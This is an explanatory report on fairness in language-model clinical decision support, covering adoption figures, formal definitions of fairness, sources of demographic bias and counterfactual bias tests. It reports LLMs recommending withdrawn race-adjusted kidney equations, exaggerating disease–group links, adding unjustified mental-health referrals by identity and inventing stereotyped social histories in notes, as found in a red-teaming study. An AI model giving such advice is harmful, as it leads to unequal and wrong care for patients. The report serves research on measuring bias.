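# Language-model decision support in medicine: fairness, monitoring, institutional governance and the clinician's role

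## What is language-model decision support, and what would make it unfair?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice about diagnosis, testing or treatment. Older forms include drug-interaction warnings and scores that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. A newer form uses a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in response to what a user writes. A clinician can describe a patient in ordinary sentences and get a list of possible diagnoses, a suggested test, a level of urgency or a treatment plan. This raises a question of fairness because the description usually includes the patient's age and sex, and often their race, first language, job or insurance, any of which can change the LLM's response.

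### One consultation, from note to advice

In a hypothetical case, a 52-year-old woman comes to a clinic with two days of nausea, tiredness and an ache between her shoulder blades. The clinician examines her and types a note into the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores patients' notes, results and orders. He then asks for advice, though some tools, such as AI Consult in Kenyan primary-care clinics, run in the background and need no request. The software assembles a single block of text that contains, in order, instructions the vendor or hospital wrote in advance (for instance, to list the diagnoses a clinician must not miss), the note, and the parts of the record the software has selected. The LLM receives only this text and replies that the symptoms could come from the heart, so the clinician should record an electrocardiogram and measure troponin today.

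When a clinician reviews the model's output and makes the decision, the arrangement is called a clinician in the loop. The clinician can accept the advice, edit it or ignore it. The best-known weakness of this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. But clinicians also leave much of the output unused. In a report on hospital deployments for the trade magazine *24×7*, Arnett describes an 11-month pilot in which an LLM drafted replies to patients' messages. Pediatric clinicians used the drafts for about 13% of messages and obstetric clinicians for about 18%. Clinicians may respond differently to advice on a diagnosis.

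Decision-support software may give the model only part of a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine opened to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025. The user picks the sources and the time range, so a diagnosis recorded only before the chosen dates doesn't reach the model. The platform sends the selected records and the question to a model that can take in that much text at once, or splits the records into chunks if no model can.

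Other tools add a search step. The assistant described in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) runs on a European university hospital's own servers and draws on hospital documents and medical literature as well as the patient's data. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, ties answers to sources that people have vetted, but it does not guarantee that they are correct. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher in Munich, told Arnett that retrieval "can fail silently", because the documents may be out of date and the model may mix them with fabricated content. Many clinicians also use tools outside the EHR, where the model has only the information the clinician types in.

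### What changes for testing

A conventional risk score outputs one number for one defined event, such as the probability that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. A hospital can check the score simply by recording it for each patient, waiting 30 days and counting how many patients returned. Doing this with its own patients and records before relying on the tool is called local validation. The hospital can repeat the count for each subgroup, meaning a set of patients who share a characteristic such as sex, race, language or income.

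Free text has no such tally, so somebody has to decide whether "consider a cardiac cause" counts as recommending an electrocardiogram. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the work involved in grading Hyperscribe, a tool that turns the sound of a consultation into chart entries. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases, at about 18 minutes each. They found treatment planning, a large part of what decision support is for, the hardest to turn into criteria.

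An LLM also usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same note can produce different advice on a second run. Rewording the question can change the advice too. Testers therefore have to run each case several times (the Hyperscribe team generated ten notes per case for every version). If a model recommends a scan for a man but not for an otherwise identical woman in a single run, the difference may be due to chance rather than bias, and testers can only find out by repeating the comparison.

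An LLM also has no fixed use. The Stanford team concluded that no set of benchmarks could anticipate every use of ChatEHR's chat window, so they sort the logs afterwards to learn what people asked. In their earlier tests, most models were good at drafting documents and messages but weaker at clinical decision support.

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time because patients, records, practice or the model have changed. With an LLM, a vendor can cause it overnight by changing the model. Four successive versions of Hyperscribe, with different instructions and data formats, all had median scores of 83% to 84%. The next version used newer underlying models and scored 95%. The tool's vendor ran that study, and it tested charting rather than advice, but the jump shows that much of a product's quality can depend on a component the hospital does not control. Updates can also make a tool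 worse, as Francisco Rodriguez Campos of the patient-safety organization ECRI warns in Arnett's report. Stanford reruns the tests for its fixed tasks whenever a model is updated or withdrawn. Busch advises buyers to ask whether they can stay on one version, test a change before adopting it and roll it back. A model card, the standard description of a model's purpose, data, testing and known limits, is only partly helpful here because whoever writes it cannot have tested the instructions and records that each hospital adds.

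### Who uses these tools

Adoption figures need careful reading because surveys tend to count note-taking software and diagnostic advice together. The best hospital data come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analyzed answers from 2,203 US hospitals surveyed between April and October 2025. It found that 81% used some form of AI. 69% used predictive AI, which estimates the likelihood of an outcome, and 77% used generative AI, which produces new text or images and includes LLMs.

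Hospital use of LLMs grew quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals used LLMs built into the electronic health record (EHR) in 2024. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, and comparing the 2024 figure with a broader count would overstate the growth. Most of the rise came from software that listens to a visit and drafts the note, which 73% of hospitals used. Some 54% reported using AI for clinical decision support, but the survey question did not separate LLMs from older predictive tools, so the share using LLM decision support is unknown and could be well below 54%. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 5.5 percentage points less likely to use generative AI than others, after adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics.

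*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), a news article from the American Medical Association (AMA), gives 81% as the share of physicians who use AI. That figure combines two groups from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), taken in January and February. In the survey, 72% used AI for at least one task, and another 9% were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI for help with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey by Doximity, a vendor, which found that more than half of US physicians were using AI daily by November.

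Surveys of this kind may understate how much advice clinicians seek, judging by usage logs. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) covers OpenEvidence, an LLM-based service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Among the roughly 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners studied, monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries, mostly about treatment and management, and often outside the clinician's specialty.

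Much of this happens without the hospital's involvement. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, by Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, reports that 36 of 54 clinicians at one Atlanta hospital were using AI in August and September 2025, although the hospital had endorsed no tool. Thirty-one of the 36 used it to generate possible diagnoses, most of them in under a quarter of encounters.

British general practitioners (GPs) have been slower. The Nuffield Trust's *AI*, an article on a survey by that health think tank, reports that 28% of 2,108 GPs used AI in clinical practice in summer 2025. The Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* adds that 28% of the 597 who named their tasks used it to support clinical decisions, which works out at roughly 8% of everyone surveyed.

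### Three meanings of fairness

People who call a clinical tool unfair may mean any of three things, each of which can be defined precisely. In the formulas below, the vertical bar means "given" and *g* is the patient's group.

The first sense of fairness is that advice should stay the same when only the patient's identity changes. If *x* is the clinical facts of a case, *g* the patient's group and *R* a recommendation, fairness in this sense requires P(*R* | *x*, *g* = 1) = P(*R* | *x*, *g* = 2). The formula compares probabilities because a single answer may vary by chance. Researchers check for this kind of fairness with a counterfactual test, in which they change only the patient's stated identity and compare the model's answers.

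Fairness can also mean equal error rates. Let *D* mean that the patient has the disease, *T* that the tool flags it, and *g* the patient's group. The tool should catch the same share of sick patients in each group, P(*T* | *D*, *g* = 1) = P(*T* | *D*, *g* = 2), and raise false alarms for the same share of healthy ones, P(*T* | not *D*, *g* = 1) = P(*T* | not *D*, *g* = 2). The tool's sensitivity is the share of sick patients it catches, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. No counterfactual test can measure either, because both require knowing which patients had the disease.

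Fairness can also require that a positive result be equally likely to be correct in both groups: P(*D* | *T*, *g* = 1) = P(*D* | *T*, *g* = 2). This version is closest to a clinician's own question, since she sees the flag and has to judge how far to believe it.

A tool often cannot satisfy all three at once, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 patients, one with a disease rate of 20% and the other with a rate of 10%.

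| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Sick patients flagged (80%) | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged (10%) | 80 | 90 |
| All patients flagged | 240 | 170 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66.7% | 47.1% |

The test has the same error rates in both groups, yet a flag is right two times in three in group 1 and less than half the time in group 2. The gap comes from the groups' different disease rates, not from a prejudice built into the test. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and disease rate *p*, the share of flags that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), which rises with *p*. When an imperfect test has equal error rates, its flags must therefore be right more often in the group where the disease is more common.

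A developer could achieve the third kind of fairness by giving up the second. For flags in group 2 to be right 66.7% of the time while the test still catches 80 of the group's 100 sick patients, it could flag no more than 40 of the 900 healthy ones, a false-alarm rate of 4.4% against 10% in group 1. With the same underlying test, the developer would usually reach 66.7% by requiring stronger evidence before flagging anyone in group 2, which would make the test miss more of that group's sick patients.

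This problem also affects the first kind of fairness. Suppose a tool recommends treatment whenever the probability of disease exceeds 50%, and two patients have the same positive result and differ only in group. An accurate tool that knows the group would estimate their probabilities of disease at 66.7% and 47.1%, and would recommend treatment for only the first. It would fail a counterfactual test because its estimates are correct. Whether that is a fault depends on what the group label stands for.

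### When a difference is justified, and when it reaches the patient

A difference in advice is medically justified when good evidence shows that the patient characteristic behind it changes the likelihood of a disease or the effect of a treatment, even after accounting for everything else in the note. For example, advising a pregnancy test before a CT scan for a woman of 30 but not for a man of 30 is clearly justified. It is not justified to recommend weaker pain relief for the same broken wrist because the note mentions a homeless shelter. Housing is a proxy variable here, meaning a detail that carries information about a group without naming it. Whether such a detail is relevant depends on the decision. A patient without a refrigerator may need a different form of insulin, but her chest pain is no less urgent.

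Fairness is harder to judge when a group label stands in for something nobody measured. If a disease is more common in group 1 because more of its members work with a toxic solvent, a better tool would use each patient's exposure to the solvent. The recorded rate may also be wrong. If doctors have tested group 2 less often, they have missed some of its cases, and advice based on the 10% figure will look accurate but continue that neglect.

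A difference in advice also does not necessarily lead to a difference in health. In the invented consultation, suppose the model suggests a troponin test for a man and only an antacid for the woman. This affects her care only if the clinician follows the advice instead of ordering the test anyway, and it harms her health only if she had a heart problem that the test would have caught in time. Identical advice can also lead to unequal health, since a model may tell two patients to see a cardiologist within a week when only one of them can afford the visit. Counterfactual tests detect differences in advice quickly and cheaply, without involving patients. Detecting a difference in health takes a study that follows real patients and records what their clinicians did and how they fared, with enough people in each subgroup to tell a real gap from chance.

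## How can a model come to treat similar patients differently?

Unequal advice from an LLM can originate in its training text or the patient record it reads, both of which people wrote, or in the goal that developers set during training. Researchers know much more about whether a model's answers differ between groups than about why. To trace a biased answer to its cause, researchers have to change the training text, or something inside the model, and see whether the answer changes. Few studies have done this, so most explanations of a measured bias are still inferences.

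### Discredited formulas in the training text

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work from the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which a laboratory calculates from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Older US equations also raised the result for Black patients. In one of them, known as MDRD, the calculation for a man is

eGFR = 175 × creatinine^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203) × 1.212 if he is Black

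For a 73-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the equation estimates kidney function at 49.7 if he is White and 60.2 if he is Black. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimate stays below 60 for three months, so the same blood test results could lead to a diagnosis for a White man but not for a Black man. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* explains that the higher estimates could delay referral to a specialist and transplantation. In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organizations recommended an equation without race. When the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham dropped the race adjustment, it reclassified one in three Black patients, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*.

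Lung formulas have a similar history. A race adjustment lowers the volume that counts as normal for a Black patient, so damaged lungs can be classed as healthy. Such adjustments can also improve predictions in one population and worsen them in another. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) reports that including race cut the prediction error for Asian participants in UK Biobank, a large British dataset, by between 23% and 48%. In a US survey, including race raised the error by 2% to 19%.

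These formulas appeared in textbooks and on websites for years, and LLMs learn from both. For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Physicians checked the answers for debunked claims about race and found some from every model. In some runs, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended the race-adjusted kidney equation even when the question did not mention race, and justified it with a false claim about muscle mass. Race-based answers about lung capacity appeared only when the question mentioned a Black patient. All four models described nonexistent racial differences in skin thickness but correctly rejected the idea that brain size differs by race.

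Omiye and colleagues suggest that the models learned from outdated sources and that human feedback later corrected the most notorious errors. They add that nobody outside the companies can confirm this, because the training process is secret. The dates are at least consistent with the suggestion about outdated sources. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* reports that ChatGPT-3.5's training text ends in September 2021, so the old kidney equations would have appeared in it far more often than the new one.

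Those models are long out of date, but later tests suggest that the kidney error lasted longer than some of the others. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical LLM, the same nine questions. Its answers about lungs, brains and genetics were sound, but it still recommended race-adjusted kidney calculators. Most of the human raters did not flag those answers as biased. This matters because developers use human ratings to train models to avoid bad answers.

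In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much three models adjusted eGFR estimates for race. They invented 20,000 patients with random values for age, sex, creatinine and race (Black or White), and asked each model to estimate every patient's eGFR. They then fitted an equation of the standard form to the answers to find the multiplier each model was in effect applying to Black patients.

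| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2021 equation | none |
| 2009 equation, now withdrawn | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

Claude's multiplier was larger than the one in either old equation, so it was probably not just applying one of them. GPT-4 and Claude also overestimated kidney function in general, averaging about a fifth above the 2021 equation. The study appeared in April 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024, and comparable measurements of current models seem to be lacking. AIMS's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed*, a Stanford listing of a 167-item test, marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. But the test measures whether a model can recognize race-based reasoning in a given answer, so a model could pass it and still use an old equation in its own advice.

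Tests can even reward models for using the old formula. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, audited the 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench Verified, a widely used test of medical arithmetic. Guidelines had replaced four of them, including MDRD, but the test still counts their results as correct. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) includes a worked example that identifies the missing sex coefficient in a program's MDRD equation as an error but keeps the race multiplier. The model is only calculating what the question requires, but tuning a model on such questions further trains it to use a withdrawn equation.

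### Exaggerated links between groups and diseases

Some diseases are more common in some groups, and a good diagnostician uses that, but a model can go wrong by exaggerating the difference. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write 1,000 US patient cases for each of 18 conditions, then compared the invented patients with published US figures. The share of Black patients was too high by a median of 44 percentage points with o3-mini and 31 with DeepSeek-R1. In an earlier study, the figure for GPT-4 was 15. The conditions with too many Black patients included sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. When most real patients with a condition were of one sex, the models made that majority too large.

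If a model carried such a distortion into diagnosis, it would affect patients in every group. By Bayes' rule, the disease rate in a group is proportional to the group's share of all patients with the disease. Suppose Black patients make up 40% of the people with a disease and a model behaves as if they made up 60%. It will overestimate the risk for a Black patient by half (60/40 = 1.5) and underestimate it for everyone else by a third (40/60 = 0.67). A White woman with a cough caused by sarcoidosis might then wait longer for the right test, while a Black woman with a similar cough might be tested for sarcoidosis when she has something else.

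However, writing a case is a different task from diagnosing one. If 60% of patients with a disease are women and a model always writes the most typical case, every patient it invents for that disease will be a woman, even if its estimate of the real rate is accurate. Docking and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 cases and found that it chose patients by noting that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without citing any numbers. This is consistent with the model choosing the most typical patient, but the sample is small.

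The exaggeration may come from the training text. In *Cross-Care* (2024), Chen, Gallifant and colleagues counted how often diseases and demographic groups appear together in The Pile, a public collection of training text, and compared the counts with models' outputs and with real US rates. The models' associations between diseases and groups matched the real rates poorly. Outsiders cannot make this comparison directly for most commercial models because developers rarely disclose their training data, as *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) points out.

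### Records that are already unequal

Even a model with perfect medical knowledge has to rely on the patient's record. Suppose a man with sickle cell disease arrives in severe pain, and a clinician described him as "drug-seeking" in the note from his last visit. An LLM that reads the note may suggest a weaker painkiller than it would for a similar patient whose clinician wrote that he "has had frequent painful crises".

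Stigmatizing language is more common in some patients' notes than in others. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, searched 40,113 notes at a Chicago medical center for words such as "noncompliant" and "resistant". Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of White patients of having at least one such word in their notes. This language also influences readers. Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018), in *Do Words Matter?*, gave medical students and residents one of two notes about the same sickle cell patient. Those who read the stigmatizing version thought worse of him and chose less aggressive pain treatment. Neither study involved an LLM, so we can only infer that one would respond to such notes as people do, but the inference is reasonable because LLMs learn from human writing.

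Past clinical decisions are also unequal. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) notes that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain compared with White patients'. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study of more than five million US emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than White women to get too low an urgency level. Training a model to match nurses' triage levels trains it to repeat that pattern.

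Gaps in a record are harder to notice than hostile language. If a chart mentions no heart disease, the patient may have a healthy heart, or nobody may have examined it. People who change hospitals often or delay visits because of cost have shorter records, as may those who speak through an interpreter. In the consultation described earlier, an old abnormal electrocardiogram would have strengthened the case for a troponin test. If an earlier doctor dismissed the woman's chest pain as anxiety and never ordered an electrocardiogram, the model has less evidence of a heart problem today.

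### Learning the wrong target

A model can also do what its developers trained it to do and still be unfair, because they chose the wrong thing to predict. The standard example predates clinical LLMs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need.

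The researchers compared its scores with the actual health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. The software therefore treated lower spending as lower need. If the program had chosen patients by illness, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

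Much of this also applies to LLMs. In the first stage of training, an LLM learns to predict the next word of existing text. For a treatment plan, it learns to predict what doctors tend to write, which is not always the best care for the patient. If doctors have tended to write down weaker pain relief for one group, a model that predicts their notes well will do the same. In a later stage, developers often reward answers that human raters prefer, which also uses approval as a stand-in for correctness. Raters can approve wrong answers, as they did when they accepted Med-PaLM 2's race-adjusted calculators.

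The cost software is only partly comparable to an LLM. It had one known target and one numerical output, so the researchers could check its score against a better measure of need. An LLM's training combines many goals, few of which its developer publishes, and no single number in it represents need. A clinician can also tell an LLM what to aim for, for instance by asking it to rank patients by how sick they are and ignore past spending. The comparison applies most directly when a hospital trains an LLM further on its own past decisions, such as triage levels or referrals, because those decisions then become the target.

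### Clues that remain when the labels are gone

A model can treat patients differently by race even after race is deleted from their records, because other details carry the same information. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes. Models could still identify patients' race from the redacted notes, but physicians could not. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced existing bias in treatment. A clinician therefore can't tell by reading a redacted note whether the redaction worked.

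The clue can be an ordinary detail, such as how a patient reached the hospital. Zhang found that GPT-4o-mini tended to treat arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency, and that in one Boston hospital's records, White patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive that way. Together, these findings imply that White patients would get more urgent scores for the same symptoms. But the study measured these two patterns separately, and its test cases still stated each patient's race. The sentence about the ambulance also mentioned a delay in finding transport, which could itself suggest a worse condition.

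Both results fit the argument in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* (Abdalla, James and colleagues, 2026) that taking race out of a model is not enough when the historical data are biased.

### Patients and health systems the model knows less about

A model can also do worse for a group because its training data contains less about them. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Owodunni and colleagues, 2025) collected about 15,000 questions from medical schools in 16 African countries and tested 30 LLMs on them. The models did worse on the multiple-choice questions than on US licensing-exam questions, and their accuracy varied by country and specialty. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. The questions were in English, so the study does not show how well models handle notes in Swahili or Amharic.

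Some of these errors involve rules that differ from place to place. Doctors use a points score to decide who with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, needs a drug to prevent clots. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues note that the 2023 US guideline keeps a point for being female, while the 2024 European guideline drops it. A 60-year-old woman whose only risk factor besides her sex is high blood pressure therefore scores 2 in the US version and 1 in the European one. The European guideline recommends the drug at 2 and says to consider it at 1. A model that combined the US score with the European threshold would recommend the drug too strongly, and only for women, because men score the same in both versions.

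Differences in units and date formats are another risk. Notes from a hospital that reports glucose in mmol/L, or writes the day before the month, require conversions that notes from a US clinic rarely need. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues saw models invent unit conversions even on American-style notes. They expect more such failures on foreign notes but did not test any.

Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, observes that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. A shortage of findings about Native American patients, for example, is therefore little evidence of how well models serve them.

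### Tracing an answer to its cause

A counterfactual test can show that a patient's identity changed the advice, but not which of these routes caused the change. Knowing the route matters because the remedies differ. Teaching a model the new kidney equation, for example, will not stop a hostile note in the chart from affecting its advice.

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on a large healthcare collection and two general web collections, measuring how readily they prescribed opioids to different groups of patients. The pattern of bias changed with the training text. Models trained on the healthcare collection overprescribed for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients and underprescribed for the elderly, so choosing medical sources did not remove the bias. But the pattern also changed with the model's design, and the comparison can't identify which passages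 caused the bias.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) located the internal signals that represent a patient's gender and altered them without changing the patient's note. This changed the model's estimates of the patient's risk of depression, which is direct evidence that an internal representation of gender affects a clinical prediction. It doesn't show how the model came to link gender with depression risk. The model's representation of race was more spread out and harder to alter.

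### How biased advice returns to the record

Biased output can also become input, most quickly through a single patient's chart. An LLM drafts a note containing a mistake, a busy clinician signs the note, and at the next visit an LLM processes the mistake as fact. Most US hospitals now use note-drafting software, so there are many chances for this to happen.

The mistakes can differ by race. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), Chang, Farah and colleagues had 80 clinicians, students and engineers look for failures in ChatGPT. When asked for part of a medical note, the model added an invented social history. It gave a White patient a supportive family, a teaching job and a love of gardening, but described a Black patient as divorced, living alone and having strained relations with his family. A later reader, human or machine, might decide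 that the Black patient had nobody to look after him at home and keep him in hospital longer. *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 had given Black male patients a safari trip in South Africa, which could lead a doctor to look for tropical infections.

Training can also reinforce differences more slowly, because a model's recommendations affect the records used to train it later. For example, if two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with a disease, but doctors test 80 of the sick people in group 1 and only 40 in group 2, the recorded disease rates will be 8% and 4%. A model trained on those records will treat the disease as twice as common in group 1. If it recommends tests in the same proportion, the next records will again contain twice as many cases from group 1, which will seem to confirm the false difference. If it recommends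 a test only when the estimated risk is above 5%, nobody in group 2 will get one, and the group's recorded rate will fall toward zero.

Researchers have observed several parts of this loop, but none of these studies followed an error from a model's advice into the record and back into later advice, so the full loop remains a prediction. The slower version is most plausible where hospitals train models on their own records, since the makers of general-purpose LLMs have limited access to private charts. It would also be hard to notice, because the records contain no results for patients who weren't tested. A hospital would have to test some patients in group 2 regardless of the model's advice in order to find the error.

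## How much does the advice change when only the patient's identity changes?

When researchers change only the patient's stated identity in a case, most LLMs change their urgency rating only slightly, but some greatly change their advice about mental-health assessment. Several models unexpectedly rate cases as more urgent when the patient is described as Black or homeless. These counterfactual tests are easy to run, but their results are easy to misread because an LLM can also change its answer by chance.

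### How the test works

The tester starts with a short case, or vignette, that gives the patient's age, symptoms, history and vital signs but no other detail of identity. For the woman in the earlier consultation, this control version would describe "a 52-year-old patient" with nausea, tiredness and an ache between the shoulder blades. The tester then makes copies that differ by a few words, such as "a 52-year-old Black woman" or "a 52-year-old homeless patient", and discards any that make no medical sense, such as a man with a complication of pregnancy. The tester gives the model each copy in a separate conversation and asks the same question every time. Many testers offer a fixed set of answers, such as urgent or non-urgent, so nobody has to interpret free text.

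If a model recommends more scans for rich patients than for poor ones, it may be recommending extra scans for the rich or omitting scans for the poor. Only comparing each group with the control can show which.

The tester also has to separate bias from chance. Suppose a model recommends a troponin test in 70% of runs, whoever the patient is. If the tester runs the man's version once and the woman's version once, the answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) even without bias. If the true rates are instead 80% for the man and 60% for the woman, the answers will differ only slightly more often, 44% of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6).

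The direction of the differences is much more informative than the flip rate, which is the share of pairs with different answers. In the biased case, only the man gets the test in 32% of pairs and only the woman in 12%. The difference, 20 percentage points, equals the gap between the true rates because chance differences are equally common in both directions and cancel out. The flip rate means little until the tester knows how often the model gives different answers to identical text.

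With a single case, a tester would need about 80 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting that 20-point gap. Researchers often use hundreds of cases instead and run each version once. This gives them a usable average for each group, but they can't tell whether identity caused the change in any particular answer.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

The best-known test of this kind, run by the medical school of the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's summary, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions (31 identities and a control), and the researchers collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The questions covered urgency, further tests, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental-health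 assessment.

Mental health produced the largest differences. The models recommended a mental health assessment for 74% of homeless patients, 77% of White homeless patients and 80% of Black homeless patients, according to Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals*, a news report with comments from one of the researchers. The difference between Black and White homeless patients was only three points. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) adds that the researchers compared the models' answers with physicians' judgments as well as with the control. The models recommended assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as the physicians judged necessary.

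The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. They directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients toward urgent care and invasive procedures more often than they did the control. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper that reviews the study, notes that the patterns appeared in all nine models and persisted after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons.

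An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), breaks the differences down by model. It used 500 synthetic cases, 23 identities and a control, and collected 432,000 answers from nine models. The figures below come from that preprint, so they illustrate the pattern and are not the final results.

| Question | Average difference from the control, by model | Examples of large differences |
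|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 0.7% to 2.3% | Homeless patients, Gemma-2-9B: urgent 5.6 points more often. Black and Native American patients, Llama-3.1-70B: 5.0 points more often |
| Which further tests? | 0.3% to 1.2% | High-income patients, Qwen-2-72B: 0.22 steps higher |
| Where to treat? | 1.0% to 2.4% | Homeless patients, Phi-3.5-mini: 0.23 steps higher |
| Mental-health assessment? | 2.2% to 25.0% | Homeless patients, GPT-4o: 84 points more often. Transgender men, GPT-4o: 58 points more often |

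The scale for tests has four levels, from no tests to advanced imaging, and the scale for treatment runs from outpatient care to intensive care. A difference of 0.22 levels could mean that 22 of every 100 high-income patients moved up one level.

The urgency results are weak evidence by themselves, because the researchers made 207 urgency comparisons (23 groups in nine models) and ran each version only once. When they pooled all nine models, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely than the control to get an urgent rating. But the mental-health differences are far too large to be due to chance.

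Those differences are also hard to justify medically. Omar's team selected cases in which at least five of the nine models added a mental-health assessment when the patient's identity was included, and two physicians found no clinical reason for the assessment in any of these cases. In one, a 45-year-old had lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. Models recommended an assessment when the patient was described as gay, bisexual, transgender or even heterosexual. The heterosexual label had this effect in four of the five cases reproduced in the preprint.

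Part of the effect therefore comes from mentioning sexual orientation at all in a note where it has no obvious purpose. Comparing a labeled case with an unlabeled control generally has this weakness, which comparing two labels avoids. Omar and colleagues report that a difference remained in this stricter comparison, with LGBTQIA+ patients getting the recommendation about 32% more often than heterosexual patients.

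### Gender and urgency in real emergency records

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1, for someone who needs immediate resuscitation, to 5, for someone who can safely wait. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested how five LLMs assign these levels to men and women. The researchers built 9,346 pairs of vignettes from the records of a Boston hospital, using each patient's real age, complaint, vital signs and medications. The two versions in a pair differed only in gender and first name. The researchers invented the names because the records contain none.

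They also ran every pair with the name, age and gender deleted. That leaves the two versions nearly identical, so any remaining disagreement should be mostly due to chance. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the pairs in which the man did.

| Model | Pairs with different levels | The same, with identity deleted | Less urgent for the woman : less urgent for the man | Net share of pairs against the woman |
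|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8% |

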